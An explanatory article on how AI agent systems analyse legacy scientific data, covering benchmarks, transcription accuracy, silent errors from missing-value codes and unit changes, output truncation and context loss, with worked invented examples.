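# AI scientist systems that analyse legacy scientific data: reliability, limits and verification

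## Legacy scientific data and the systems that analyse them

Legacy scientific data are measurements and records made for one purpose that a later researcher wants to use for another. They are often in obsolete formats, and the people who could explain them may have retired or died. Research groups and companies now use AI scientist systems to analyse such data. In this software, one or more AI agents plan and carry out research tasks. An agent is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that uses tools to do things such as open files and run code, then chooses its next step based on the results. A one-sentence request can start hours of these steps and produce a written report with figures, uncertainties and references.

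### What the archives hold and what they lack

Particle physics has some of the best-documented archives. A collider experiment stores its data as events, each a record of what the detector registered in a single collision. AI agents have worked on events from ALEPH and DELPHI, two detectors at the LEP collider near Geneva in the 1990s, and on public data from CMS, a detector at the newer Large Hadron Collider.

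Many of chemistry's older records are on paper. *Unlocking Hidden Chemical Knowledge Through AI*, from PSDI, a British data service for the physical sciences, describes how the company Data Revival converted over 2,000 handwritten experimental records at the University of Southampton into a searchable database. PSDI estimates that the records hold 3,000 chemist-years of work, which only makes sense if a "record" is something like a whole notebook. PSDI, which also distributes the service, gives no error rate for the transcription.

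Biologists deposit the data behind their papers in public repositories, and these files can be very large. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) is a test for agents built from 20 published studies, each with 7 to 241 gigabytes of data. Other datasets are small spreadsheets, such as decades of river or soil measurements kept by one person, with column headings that made sense to them. Instrument files, the direct output of a mass spectrometer or a microscope, often come in a format that only the manufacturer's software can open.

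Researchers prefer raw data, meaning what the instrument recorded before anyone corrected, selected or summarised it, because they can redo every later step. Many legacy files are not raw. In a spreadsheet of monthly averages, for example, somebody has already chosen which days to leave out, and readers can no longer see which days those were.

Some old measurements are worth reanalysing because nobody can repeat them. LEP has closed, and no one can sample a river as it was in 1974. PSDI lists needless repeat experiments among the consequences of unsearchable records. Old data can also answer newer questions. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, used agents to make the first measurement on LEP data of the Lund plane, a map of the radiation inside a spray of particles. Much of the data has also never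 had enough people to analyse it. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a study of ATLAS detector data, describes human time as the scarcest resource in the big collaborations and points to large regions where new particles might appear but nobody has searched.

The usual gap in a legacy file is metadata, the information needed to interpret the data, such as units, calibration, sample identity and the codes for missing values. Calibration is often the most serious loss. A detector records a voltage, and the calibration is the measured relation used to convert that voltage into an energy. Without it, the file still opens, but a physicist cannot use the numbers. Sometimes the program that read the format no longer runs on current machines. Knowledge of exceptions, such as the week when a sensor came loose or the batch that somebody relabelled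 by hand, is probably lost first.

Agents can recover some of this missing information from the data. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, describes an Anthropic benchmark called BioMysteryBench, which removes details such as the sample's origin from real biological data and scores agents on working them out by analysis. This is feasible because gene activity differs between tissues. A lost note about a loose sensor is harder to recover unless the readings look odd.

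Publications fill part of the gap. Moreno and colleagues built a searchable library of ALEPH and DELPHI papers because a language model's training rarely covers an old detector in enough detail to be useful. Of 1,503 catalogue entries for ALEPH, they found source material for 721 and converted 575 into usable text. For DELPHI, they converted 1,868 of 4,305. More than half of the catalogued literature was therefore unavailable to the agents, even though these experiments were presumably far better documented than the work of most laboratories.

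### From a request to a report

Just Furnish Context, a framework built by Moreno and colleagues, is a useful example because it starts with so little input. A request might be to "measure the hadronic cross-section of the Z boson using ALEPH data", which means finding how likely the collisions were to produce Z particles that then broke up into sprays of other particles. The framework passes this request to Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, with general instructions on how physicists run an analysis but no template for this particular one.

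The language model inside the agent only takes in and produces text. When it produces a command, the surrounding program runs the command and adds the output to the text the model takes in next. This cycle repeats, and the average task in Koch and colleagues' test took 695 turns. The text cannot grow indefinitely because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In Just Furnish Context, the limit is one million tokens. At roughly four characters per token, the average dataset in Koch and colleagues' test, which was 67 gigabytes, would be about 17 billion tokens.

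For the Z boson request, an agent first searches the library of ALEPH papers and writes a plan that covers which events to keep, which other processes could imitate the signal, and what could bias the result. A new agent then opens the files with uproot, a Python library that reads the format particle physicists use to store events, and lists their contents and checks their quality. Next, the agent writes code that selects events by applying a true-or-false test to each one. It tries the code on about 1,000 events before running it on all of them, and uses a computing cluster if the job needs more than fifteen minutes.

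Agents also estimate the systematic uncertainties, which are possible errors from the instrument, the model or the method that more data of the same kind would not remove. For example, a thermometer that reads half a degree high will still do so after a million readings. The agents test the statistical analysis on artificial data, then run it on a random tenth of the real events. The software then stops until a human approves analysing the rest. After the full run, other agents write and typeset the report.

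Each agent in this chain starts with an empty memory and receives only the instructions and written files relevant to its task. This keeps unrelated material out of its context window. However, if one agent finds an oddity and leaves it out of its summary, the next agent will miss it unless it finds the oddity again.

The model does not need to read the events at any point in this sequence, because it writes a program that reads them. With a scanned notebook page, or a small table pasted into the prompt, the model reads the values itself and makes different kinds of mistakes. In an invented example, a spreadsheet has 1,000 rows of zinc concentrations from a river. Two rows contain −999, which the record keeper typed when a sample was missing, and the other 998 average 15.0 micrograms per litre. A model reading the rows itself might misread one 15.2 as 75.2, which would raise the average by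 0.06. On a second attempt, the error may disappear or occur in a different row. A program would not misread a digit, but if its author did not know that −999 meant a missing sample, it would treat −999 as a concentration and lower the average to 13.0 on every run.

Both are silent errors, meaning wrong results with no error message or other visible sign of failure. Having fewer bad rows is more dangerous here because the error is harder to notice. With twenty missing samples, the average would have been about −5, and anyone would have noticed because a zinc concentration cannot be negative. A reader who knows about the −999 can find the faulty line of code and fix every row at once, but a misread digit leaves no trace in the code, so the only way to find it is to check the original page.

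### The systems and what they can do in late 2026

Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025) takes a dataset and an open-ended goal and works for up to 12 hours. It writes an average of 42,000 lines of code per run, and its data-analysis and literature agents share one running summary of the findings. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, pairs literature agents with Finch, an agent that analyses laboratory results such as RNA sequencing. Human analysts working on the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an application in which a coordinating agent hands out work, a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations, and each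 figure comes with the code that made it. Just Furnish Context, a particle physics system from a group based at MIT, uses panels of reviewer agents and one human approval step.

BixBench3 is the clearest measure of how well current models can analyse other people's raw biological data. An agent gets the data, the research objective and the original study's methods, and has to reproduce the study's tables and other reported outputs. An output passes if it is close enough to the published one to keep the same biological meaning. In August 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, passed on 48% of outputs. By the end of November, Edison Scientific's leaderboard, *BixBench3* (2026), listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 52.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 51.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 50.2%. Even for the top model, nearly half of the outputs were still wrong, missing or in the wrong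 format.

Physicists sound more confident. Moreno and colleagues write that an expert giving their agents' reports a cursory review would typically not distinguish them from those of a junior graduate student. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), a review, reports that the Dr. Sai system at the BESIII experiment in China has a success rate above 90% in completing analyses from plain-language requests, though a completed analysis can still give the wrong answer. The Z+jets study concluded that AI systems in August 2026 were worse than a competent human researcher at extracting physics from data, but that the gap was "not very wide".

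The most visible change in the autumn of 2026 has been in scale. In October, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a joint project with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026), nearly 2,000 agents analysed the effects of 1,947 gene disruptions across about 7.7 million mouse-brain cells in 32 minutes. In 75% of blind comparisons, biologists preferred the many-agent report to one produced by a single agent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), rightly cautions that this preference is not a measure of accuracy. The proposed explanations still need laboratory tests.

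Other groups also report findings from existing data. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that built a survival model from blood proteins. The model predicted survival in a group of people whose data the evaluators had held back. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents searching DNA datasets with only high-level direction found a new enzyme system whose function is still unknown. Two weeks later, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the finding was in dispute.

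### Where errors enter

A system that analyses a stored file can make errors at four stages: reading the values, understanding what they mean, choosing the analysis, and stating the conclusion. Any of these errors could occur in an analysis of the zinc spreadsheet.

A reading error occurs when the number in the analysis differs from the number in the file, as with the misread 15.2. A program may also drop a cell containing "<5", the usual way to write "too little to measure", because it is text. The cleanest samples would then be missing from the analysis, and the river would look dirtier than it was. Data are harder to read correctly from laboratory images and failed runs than from tidy published figures, which is why OpenAI built BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks on raw experimental data that it introduced in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*.

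An agent can copy every value correctly and still misunderstand the data. It might treat −999, a code for a missing value, as a measurement, or overlook a change from milligrams to micrograms halfway down a column. Particle physics data can be misread in subtler ways. For example, two apparently similar sets of collisions may have passed through different triggers, the fast filters that choose which collisions a detector keeps. *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data* (2026) warns that an agent without further guidance might pick the wrong trigger or overlook restrictions that come with the public version of the data, and the code would still run. Legacy data are most vulnerable to this kind of mistake because the metadata and the people that could have prevented it are missing.

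A person or a system must then choose the analysis. If the early zinc samples all come from summer and the later ones from the whole year, a simple trend line mixes seasonal differences with change over decades. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such choices in genomics and biomedicine. Koch and colleagues describe each problem as requiring 3 to 13 interdependent statistical decisions, so a reasonable-looking but wrong early choice spoils the later ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems in June 2026. The same model scored 48% on BixBench3, where the prompt names the method. A lower score is expected when the model must choose the method itself, but the gap does not measure the effect of that choice because the tests differ in too many other ways, including GeneBench-Pro's use of simulated data.

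The last place an analysis can go wrong is the sentence that reports the result. A report might state that closing a smelter cleaned a river when the data show only that zinc fell after the closure. Kosmos made a similar error when it analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice. It matched the original researchers' numbers almost exactly, but then ruled out the explanation that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch. As Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, the dataset held only the levels of each molecule at one moment, and settling that question requires measuring how fast the molecules form over time.

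## Reading spreadsheets, notebooks and old file formats

Before anyone can analyse an old record, a person or an agent has to recognise the file format or handwriting, extract the values, attach units and conditions to them, work out the codes and abbreviations, and document every change. *Application and Evaluation of the Hoffman et al. (2020) Data Rescue Framework* (Ferguson, Cape and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology did all this by hand for one small dataset. The dataset covers the chemistry of cloud and rain water at Bowbeat, near Edinburgh, from 2003 to 2006.

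The measurements were in an 837-kilobyte Excel 97–2003 spreadsheet. Most of the variables and units had no definition, some formulas gave errors, and values were missing without explanation. An atmospheric chemist at the centre helped to identify the variables, but questions remained, so the team tracked down a researcher who had led the original project, who suggested checking the ion balance. Rainwater carries no net electric charge, so the charges of its dissolved ions should cancel. If they don't, the sample may be contaminated, or somebody may have analysed or recorded it wrongly. The team removed some data on this basis and flagged others, which left a better dataset with fewer values. They used an R script to make the changes and write the new file, so the code is a record of what they changed.

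### Repeating the clean-up with language models

In *Comparing and Evaluating LLMs for Efficient and Responsible Data Rescue*, Ferguson, Cape and colleagues (2026) then repeated the job with the free versions of Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude. Their prompts followed the manual procedure: assess the dataset, write code to clean it, search the web for related publications, and draft the documentation. They graded the output against the manual results.

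The manual work took an estimated 134.5 hours, and using the models with human checking would take an estimated 92, a saving of 32%. Most of the saving came from assessing the dataset, drafting documentation and writing code. Claude scored highest for accuracy, with 4.5 on what appears to be a five-point scale, followed by ChatGPT with 4.1 and Copilot with 3.3. ChatGPT's output was the most usable without major rework (4.5, against 4.1 for Claude and 3.5 for Copilot). Copilot was the most erratic, though sometimes insightful.

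The assessment task shows that total scores can be misleading. The models rated the uncleaned dataset from 1 to 5 on 18 factors, such as completeness and obstacles to recovery. ChatGPT's total was 76, the same as the human's, but only because their differences on 10 of the 18 factors cancelled out. The largest difference was on associated publications, which the human rated 5, ChatGPT and Copilot rated 2, and Claude rated 3. This weakness matters because the old files contained very little about the experimental design or the instruments, and the team had relied on those publications to fill the gap.

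In this small trial, the team used one dataset and ran each prompt once. They warn of "subtle and significant" hallucinations but did not count them. The finished dataset was also already public, so a model with web search could in principle have found some of the answers. I trust the rough size of the time saving more than the ranking of the three models, which might well be different with paid versions.

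### Old file formats and handwriting

Current software still opens the Bowbeat spreadsheet. A binary file from a discontinued instrument can be much harder to read, because it stores numbers as bytes and the description of the layout may be lost. An agent can examine the bytes, guess the layout and write a program to read the file. There seem to be no published error rates for agents doing this with obsolete formats, so the following case is invented.

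Suppose an instrument stored each reading in two bytes. The bytes 1 and 44 mean 300 in one order and 11,265 in the other. Getting the order wrong would scramble the whole file, which would be easy to notice. Reading unsigned numbers as signed ones, which can be negative, would be harder to notice. Every reading up to 32,767 would come out right, but 40,000 would become −25,536. The mistake would affect only the strongest readings, such as the tallest peaks in a spectrum, and an agent that discarded negative values as noise would delete those readings.

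There are much better measurements of how accurately AI reads handwriting. Some 16,000 volunteers had already typed in more than five million weather observations from British paper records. In *Robot Rainfall Rescue*, Philip Brohan of Britain's Met Office used these transcriptions as the correct answers to test three small vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text. Without extra training, at least two of the three agreed on the correct rainfall value only about half the time, and on a wrong one 5–10% of the time. After Brohan trained them on 1,000 of the 66,000 sheets, each model read about 95% of the values correctly. At least two agreed on the correct value in about 98% of cases and on a wrong one in about 1%. Human volunteers are about 97% accurate.

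In an archive of five million values, that 1% would be 50,000 wrong numbers that had passed the agreement check. It is also more than chance would produce. If each model independently misread 5% of the values, two or more would misread the same value about 0.7% of the time, and their wrong numbers would often differ. The models therefore probably tend to misread some of the same entries, so adding more models of the same kind would help less than if their errors were independent.

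A follow-up, *Auto Daily Rainfall*, dealt with 660,000 denser pages of daily readings without known answers. Brohan trained five models on artificial pages with known values, then on real pages where the models agreed. Their accuracy on 64 hand-transcribed Irish sheets rose from 21–62% to 87–95%. Even a perfect transcription is only a grid of numbers, and *Auto Daily Rainfall QC* describes the further work of matching each grid to a location and checking its quality.

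Physical knowledge can also help catch misreadings. Van der Schee, Whan and colleagues at the Dutch weather institute checked whether transcribed weather variables were consistent with one another (*Using Multimodal LLMs for Digitising Handwritten Climate Records*, 2026). Up to 97% of the values that passed were correct, but the strict filter left fewer values.

A language model may silently correct or complete what the writer put on the page, a problem that older text-recognition programs mostly lacked. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) warns of this in a study of historical Uruguayan documents. The usual measure, the share of characters that are wrong, counts a one-letter misspelling of a place name the same as reading 1,250 as 7,250. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compared two models on historical texts and found the highest error rates on short lines, which offer little context.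 Table cells are very short, so a good score on old letters or books is weak evidence that a model can read old tables.

### The right number in the wrong place

A program can read nearly every digit correctly and still produce a wrong table. Zhou and Snyder (2026), in *TableVision*, tested text-recognition programs on old printed American election returns. On clean pages, the best open-source program reproduced 99.0% of the digits but put only 83.7% of the numbers in the right row and column. On three poor scans from 1888, Amazon's commercial Textract reproduced 76.7% of the digits but placed one of 1,494 numbers correctly. It had read nearly all the pages of that type sideways. In another case, an extraction treated the Union township row as a heading, so the county's totals were too low by exactly that township's votes.

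Zhou and Snyder's system, TableVision, checks each column against the total printed at its foot. If the rows don't add up to that total, the printed page may contain an arithmetic error, or the program may have left out a row, added one or misread a digit. Better digit recognition fixes only the misread digits. TableVision releases a column only if the sum matches exactly, or if two readers confirm every cell and the page's arithmetic is wrong. It never changes a digit to make a sum work, because the change would hide any other errors in the column.

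Of 2,201 columns of Wisconsin returns, TableVision accepted 2,042, flagged 118 as accurate copies of sums that were wrong in the source, and withheld 41. Official returns confirmed 933 of the 934 accepted sums that Zhou and Snyder could test. The check misses a column filed under the neighbouring candidate's name, because the column still adds up, and it can miss two misreadings that cancel each other out. It also needs a reasonably good transcription. On the 1888 scans, all 23 columns from the open-source programs that passed the check were wrong.

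Longer columns are also more likely to contain a fault. Wisconsin's general-election tables had about 1.1 faults per thousand cells. At that rate, the chance of at least one fault in a column of *R* rows is 1 − (1 − 0.0011)^*R*, or about 2% for 20 rows and 10% for 100. Shorter blocks fail less often and leave fewer rows to reread, but there are more totals to check. If checking a total takes as much work as rereading a row, the work per row is roughly 1/*R* + 0.0011*R*, which is smallest at about 30 rows. Many scientific tables have no totals. The daily rainfall registers do, and an ion balance can provide a similar check for rain chemistry.

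In a scientific paper, the details that go with a number may be many pages away from it. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) had 18 language models read 100 papers on perovskite solar cells and fill in 97 fields about the best-performing cell in each. That cell's efficiency might be in a table, its recipe in the methods section, and its stability test, which has its own temperature and humidity, in a supplementary figure. The same paper usually describes other cells too.

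The models did best on facts that a paper states only once. They did less well on conditions tied to a particular processing step or test, and worst on ordered or multi-part information, such as the sequence of layers or a list of ingredient concentrations. They almost always got the speed and duration of spin-coating (a step that spreads a liquid by spinning the cell) right, but got a sizeable share of the layer sequences wrong. For stability tests, their usual mistake was to invent a condition the paper had not specified.

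Yao and colleagues give full counts for a sample that took one model's record for each of the 100 papers, 9,700 fields in all:

| Outcome | Fields |
|---|---:|
| Correct value | 4,622 |
| Correctly left empty | 3,107 |
| Value present in the paper but left out | 1,100 |
| Wrong value | 548 |
| Value invented where the paper gave none | 323 |

The overall accuracy is about 80%, but this overstates the models' performance because an empty form would score 36.4%. Of the values the models wrote down, 16% were wrong or invented. Omissions are the largest group of errors in this mixed sample, but for most of the commercial models, wrong values outnumbered omissions. Wrong values are worse for later users, who are more likely to check the paper when a field is blank than when it contains a plausible number.

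Stronger models did better in every category, but nearly the same fields were hardest for all of them. Detailed instructions helped with conventions, such as how to write a value, but sometimes worsened results when a model had to combine evidence from different parts of the paper. The models were reading published papers, which are written for strangers, whereas laboratory notebooks are usually private and much less orderly.

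In the master's thesis *Metadata Extraction from Scientific Lab Notebooks* (Delft University of Technology), Backer (2026) tested a group of cooperating agents on seven real notebooks from plant scientists. The agents had to convert each notebook into ISA, a standard format that describes an experiment as linked entries for materials, samples, procedures and measurements. Backer illustrates the difficulties with an invented notebook modelled on the real ones. It gives a soil's maximum water content as both 155% and "apparently 140%", records that samples were dried for "??" nights, and mentions a "dryzotron", probably a home-made word for a device that grows roots in dry soil.

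Backer identified 337 entries that the agents should have produced. She rated 41% of them good, 27% sufficient and 12% insufficient, and the remaining 20% were missing. Some failures would seriously distort a later analysis. One notebook described ten treatments with different amounts of four ingredients, and the agents recorded only one preparation. Elsewhere they listed temperature and light as variables, although the experimenter had kept both the same for every plant. Another notebook mentioned sterilising material in an autoclave without giving the settings, and the agents added standard ones to the extracted procedure. Those settings may well be right, but nobody could tell from the output that they came from the model's general knowledge.

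The scores for whole notebooks ranged from 46% to 60%, and even these exclude passages that Backer could not interpret. In one notebook, she could not tell whether there should be 9 samples or 26. She used the small models GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, ran each notebook once and did all the grading herself, so she treats the results as a lower bound. Better models would surely find more of the missing entries, but they could not recover a sample count that was never clearly recorded.

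### Missing values, units and dates

This invented example includes the −999 code from the zinc spreadsheet and adds a change of units and an ambiguous date. A laboratory measured sulphate in rain four times a year, and the column heading is just "SO4".

| Date as written | Value as written | Sulphate (mg per litre) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 05/01/2004 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 05/04/2004 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 05/07/2004 | −999 | missing |
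| 05/10/2004 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 05/01/2005 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 05/04/2005 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 05/07/2005 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 05/10/2005 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

In January 2005 the laboratory began to report only the mass of the sulphur in the sulphate. Sulphur makes up a third of the mass, so the numbers fell to a third of what they had been, although the rain had not changed. Nobody altered the heading. The yearly means depend on how an agent handles the missing value and the units:

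| Treatment of the data | 2004 mean | 2005 mean | Apparent change |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Correct | 3.0 | 3.0 | none |
| −999 averaged as a concentration | −247.5 | 3.0 | impossible value |
| −999 replaced with zero | 2.25 | 3.0 | rise of 33% |
| Change of units missed | 3.0 | 1.0 | fall of 67% |
| Zero used and change of units missed | 2.25 | 1.0 | fall of 56% |

As in the zinc example, a negative mean reveals the error, but an agent may then replace −999 with zero, which makes the result believable. The missed change of units is more dangerous, because many people would expect sulphate to fall after controls on air pollution. The file contains no proof that the units changed. If the laboratory had also measured the other ions, an ion balance might reveal the change, since there would be too little negative charge from 2005.

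Unit errors are easier to spot when they produce absurd values. A daily archive from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, gives average wind speeds in tenths of a metre per second. Someone who read an entry of 52 as 52 metres per second, instead of 5.2, would record hurricane-force wind on an ordinary day. A factor-of-three error in rain chemistry is harder to notice because the values still look plausible.

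The dates in the table are day first, so the 2004 samples run from January to October. An agent that assumed the American order would place all four between 1 and 10 May. This would not change the yearly means, but it would distort the trend within the year. Sulphate fell by 0.6 milligrams per litre between 5 April and 5 October, or about 0.1 a month. With the dates misread, the same fall would appear to take six days, or 0.1 a day. An agent that compared the samples with daily weather records would also match most of them to the wrong weather.

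In every date in this table, the day and month are both 12 or lower, so an agent cannot tell from the table alone which comes first. The public description of the Bowbeat data, *Cloud and rain pollutant concentration and deposition data at Bowbeat, Peebles, 2003-2006* (2024), gives a start date of 03/09/2003, which is also ambiguous, but its end date, 28/06/2006, shows that the day comes first because 28 cannot be a month. An agent should therefore work out the date order from the whole file rather than row by row.

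*Ups and Downs with AI and Old Data* (Coleman, Ahlemeyer-Stubbe and colleagues, 2026) describes inconsistent measurements in hay yields from Cockle Park, a farm owned by Newcastle University. Researchers there have fertilised the same 14 strips of a field every year since 1897. An AI tool turned handwritten figures into a spreadsheet, and Claude Code then merged a workbook of 207 historical columns with 13 yearly sheets covering 2012 to 2024. Some of the old yields were for air-dried hay and others for oven-dried hay, which weighs less because it contains less water. If air-dried hay were 15% water, a yield of 4.0 tonnes would become 3.4 after oven drying. A series that switched from air-dried to oven-dried weights would then show a 15% drop even if the harvest had not changed.

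Some columns were labelled "POSSIBLY OVEN DRY MATTER". Claude Code flagged these and rightly left the decision to the researchers. However, an earlier researcher had written the doubt into the label, which made the uncertainty easier to spot. The sulphate column in the invented example has no such warning.

To check the merged data, Claude Code compared its output with figures that people had entered by hand for 2013 and 2014, and all 28 values matched. This is good evidence that it copied the modern sheets correctly, but much weaker evidence about the historical columns, which came from several authors and included the doubtful labels. Claude Code also compared every cell it had written with the source, but a number can match its source exactly and still be in the wrong series. Even then, Coleman and colleagues found the data hard to handle because of missing values, duplicate measurements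 and different units. They also noticed that the ease of the process made it tempting to accept the numbers without question.

Claude Code saved all its code alongside the data, so another researcher can rerun the merge. For the doubtful columns, that researcher would also need to know which drying method the team chose and why. A short note beside the original label would be enough, and would let someone reverse the decision if an old farm record ever showed it was wrong.

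## Files too large for a model to read

Five gigabytes of text is roughly 1.25 billion tokens at about four bytes per token, enough to fill a one-million-token context window 1,250 times. Tables of numbers that size probably contain even more tokens, because digits usually take more tokens than the same length of prose.

An agent with a file too large for the model to read can look at a sample, rely on a summary, or write a program that goes through every row and returns a short result. The program is usually the best choice, since an ordinary computer can read a gigabyte in seconds or minutes. Many errors with large files still arise because the agent has to decide what the program should do from the few thousand characters of data and output that reach the model.

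### Output that never reaches the model

A harness is the software that runs an agent's commands and passes the output to the model. Many harnesses shorten long outputs. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured this in an agent that diagnoses faults from operating system logs. Over 720 runs, the harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 outputs, about a third, although the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window. The harness applied a fixed limit of 6,000 characters, so a larger window would not have helped.

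The results always listed their fields in the same order, so the harness kept cutting the same fields from the end. In the cut results, an early list reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls and a late one in only 4.7%. The agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the evidence was in the early list, and 0 to 24 when it was only in the late one.

A controlled experiment was less alarming. Sehgal and colleagues repaired the agent, then cut its results short again, and it still found the faulty process in all 15 runs because that process was so active that it also appeared in other results. The main drawback was that the agent made 28% more tool calls. They also tried a log from a real deployment, in which the fault was much less conspicuous. The agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with complete results and in none of 5 with cut results. These are very few runs, but it makes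 sense that a cut does most harm when the evidence exists in only one place. This is often the case in legacy files, where a single remark in the last column may be the only record that a sensor was faulty.

Some systems truncate tool outputs much less often. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, found truncation in 0.92% of 56,164 outputs. The limit there was 100,000 characters, and the tools were designed to return short results. The wording of the truncation notice also seems to matter. When the notice included advice on narrowing the search, 76.9% of the agents' next actions narrowed it, compared with 44.0% after a notice without advice, although there were only 50 notices without advice. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes a safer design, in which the harness saves the complete output to disk and gives the model the beginning and end of the output, its full size and the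 file's location.

An agent given a long report as a file may not open it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 158 questions that required a geochemistry simulator, whose reports were up to 847,000 characters long. When the harness supplied the report as a file with a table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42–60% of runs. They mostly answered from small output files that they had set up themselves, which often held the same values with more digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent truncated this to 2.750, which was one of the wrong answer choices.

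When the agents were told to answer from the report, they almost never skipped it, and GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.6%. Telling them to round correctly made no real difference. Newer models may not need the instruction to use the report, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely skipped it anyway. But the instruction is only one sentence, and it is worth including when an archive holds a raw file, a cleaned copy and somebody's summary, because an agent could easily open the wrong one.

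### What the first rows leave out

Agents often start by previewing the first few rows of a file. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026) describes a system for finding anomalies in industrial data. To save computation, its agent similarly profiles each dataset from a handful of samples and some facts computed in advance. A few rows are enough to learn the column names but a poor guide to whether the data change later. No published figures seem to exist for how often agents wrongly take the first rows as typical, so the following example is invented.

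A light sensor recorded one reading per second throughout 2003. The file has 31,536,000 rows and takes up about 0.8 gigabytes, or roughly 200 million tokens. The light was constant, but at noon on 2 July, exactly halfway through the year, a technician raised the gain (the factor by which the instrument amplifies its signal) by 20%, and nobody recorded the change in the file. The readings average 100 before the change and 120 after it.

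A preview of ten rows covers ten seconds of 1 January, and even 1,000 rows cover less than 17 minutes. The sensor looks steady in the preview, so the agent writes a program that treats the whole year alike and gets a mean of 110 instead of 100. The error in the trend is worse, because a straight line fitted to a step halfway through a record rises by one and a half times the height of the step. The program would report that the light increased by 30 units over the year, from 95 to 125, and the statistical uncertainty would look tiny because there are 31 million readings.

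A random sample works much better. If the agent drew 1,000 rows from the whole year, about 500 would come from each half. If individual readings vary by about 30% around their average, the difference of 20 between the halves would be roughly ten times its uncertainty. The agent would still have to compare the halves, because the average of the whole sample is 110 again. Random samples also tend to miss brief faults. If the sensor had failed for one hour, a sample of 1,000 rows would have an 11% chance of including any bad readings.

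Just Furnish Context, the particle physics framework from Moreno and colleagues, uses both kinds of test. The trial on about 1,000 events can quickly find faults in the code, and the later run on a random tenth of the real events can reveal problems in the data. A random tenth of the light readings would include about 360 of the 3,600 from the bad hour. The framework also checks that the results from the tenth and the full data agree. That check would miss the change in gain, because both averages would be 110.

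Tests on a few rows can catch errors that affect the whole file. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task that used three files of hourly space-weather data with no header row. The Python function that read the files took the first row of measurements as the column names. When the program merged the files on these wrongly named columns, rows matched many unrelated rows, and the table grew 260-fold with no error message. A rule that flags growth above fivefold caught this in a trial on 100 rows.

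An agent can run a program that profiles the whole table instead of previewing part of it. *ProfiliTable* (2026) instructs an agent to do this before any other work and to report at least the number of rows and columns, the column names and types, and abnormalities such as mixed types or unexpected blanks. Repeating this profile after the merge would have revealed the 260-fold growth. The profile could easily miss the change in gain, because every row contains a valid number. To detect that change, it would also need averages for separate periods.

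### Long sessions and summaries

Koch and colleagues found that tasks in the BixBench3 test took 6.8 hours on average. Dividing the average token use by the average number of turns gives about 147,000 tokens per turn. When a context window was 90% full, the software automatically condensed the text in it. Suppose a user had explained at the start that −999 meant a missing sample only in the years before 1980. If the condensed text omitted that explanation, code that the agent wrote in the fifth hour would probably not account for it.

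*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes losses of this kind in four attempts to have agents running on 2025 models carry out machine-learning research. The coding agent made up settings instead of looking them up in the plan, and called functions from early in the project with the wrong arguments. Trehan and Chopra put the settings in a file that accompanied every task and had the agent write a log after each session. This helped, but the growing number of files became hard to manage.

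These case studies don't give failure rates, but Koch and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence. Averaged over 13 models, the agents' pass rate was 44% for outputs two analysis steps from the raw data, but only 24% for those three or more steps away. Lost instructions may partly explain the drop. However, the pass rate was just 30% for outputs that came directly from the raw data, so the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation.

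When several agents split a job, some may not report what they found. In one set of runs that Sehgal and colleagues examined, 98 of 554 worker agents reported nothing. The agent that wrote the verdict had no way to distinguish workers that had found no fault from workers that had failed to report one. About half the workers had stopped at exactly their step limit, so some had probably not finished.

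Summaries can also omit information that an agent did report. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, an experimental system built at ARIA, a British research funding agency. When Albert's log approaches the context limit, one of its agents compresses the older entries into a knowledge base. The paper treats information lost at this step as a cause of failure distinct from bad hypotheses or badly run experiments, but does not measure how often it happens.

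The agents in Kosmos share a running summary, which Mitchener and colleagues call a structured world model. In each cycle, Kosmos assigns up to ten data-analysis or literature-search tasks, adds summaries of the results to the world model, and queries it to choose the next tasks. An average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature searches, which Kosmos condenses into three or four reports. Without the summaries, the output of so many tasks would soon overflow a context window.

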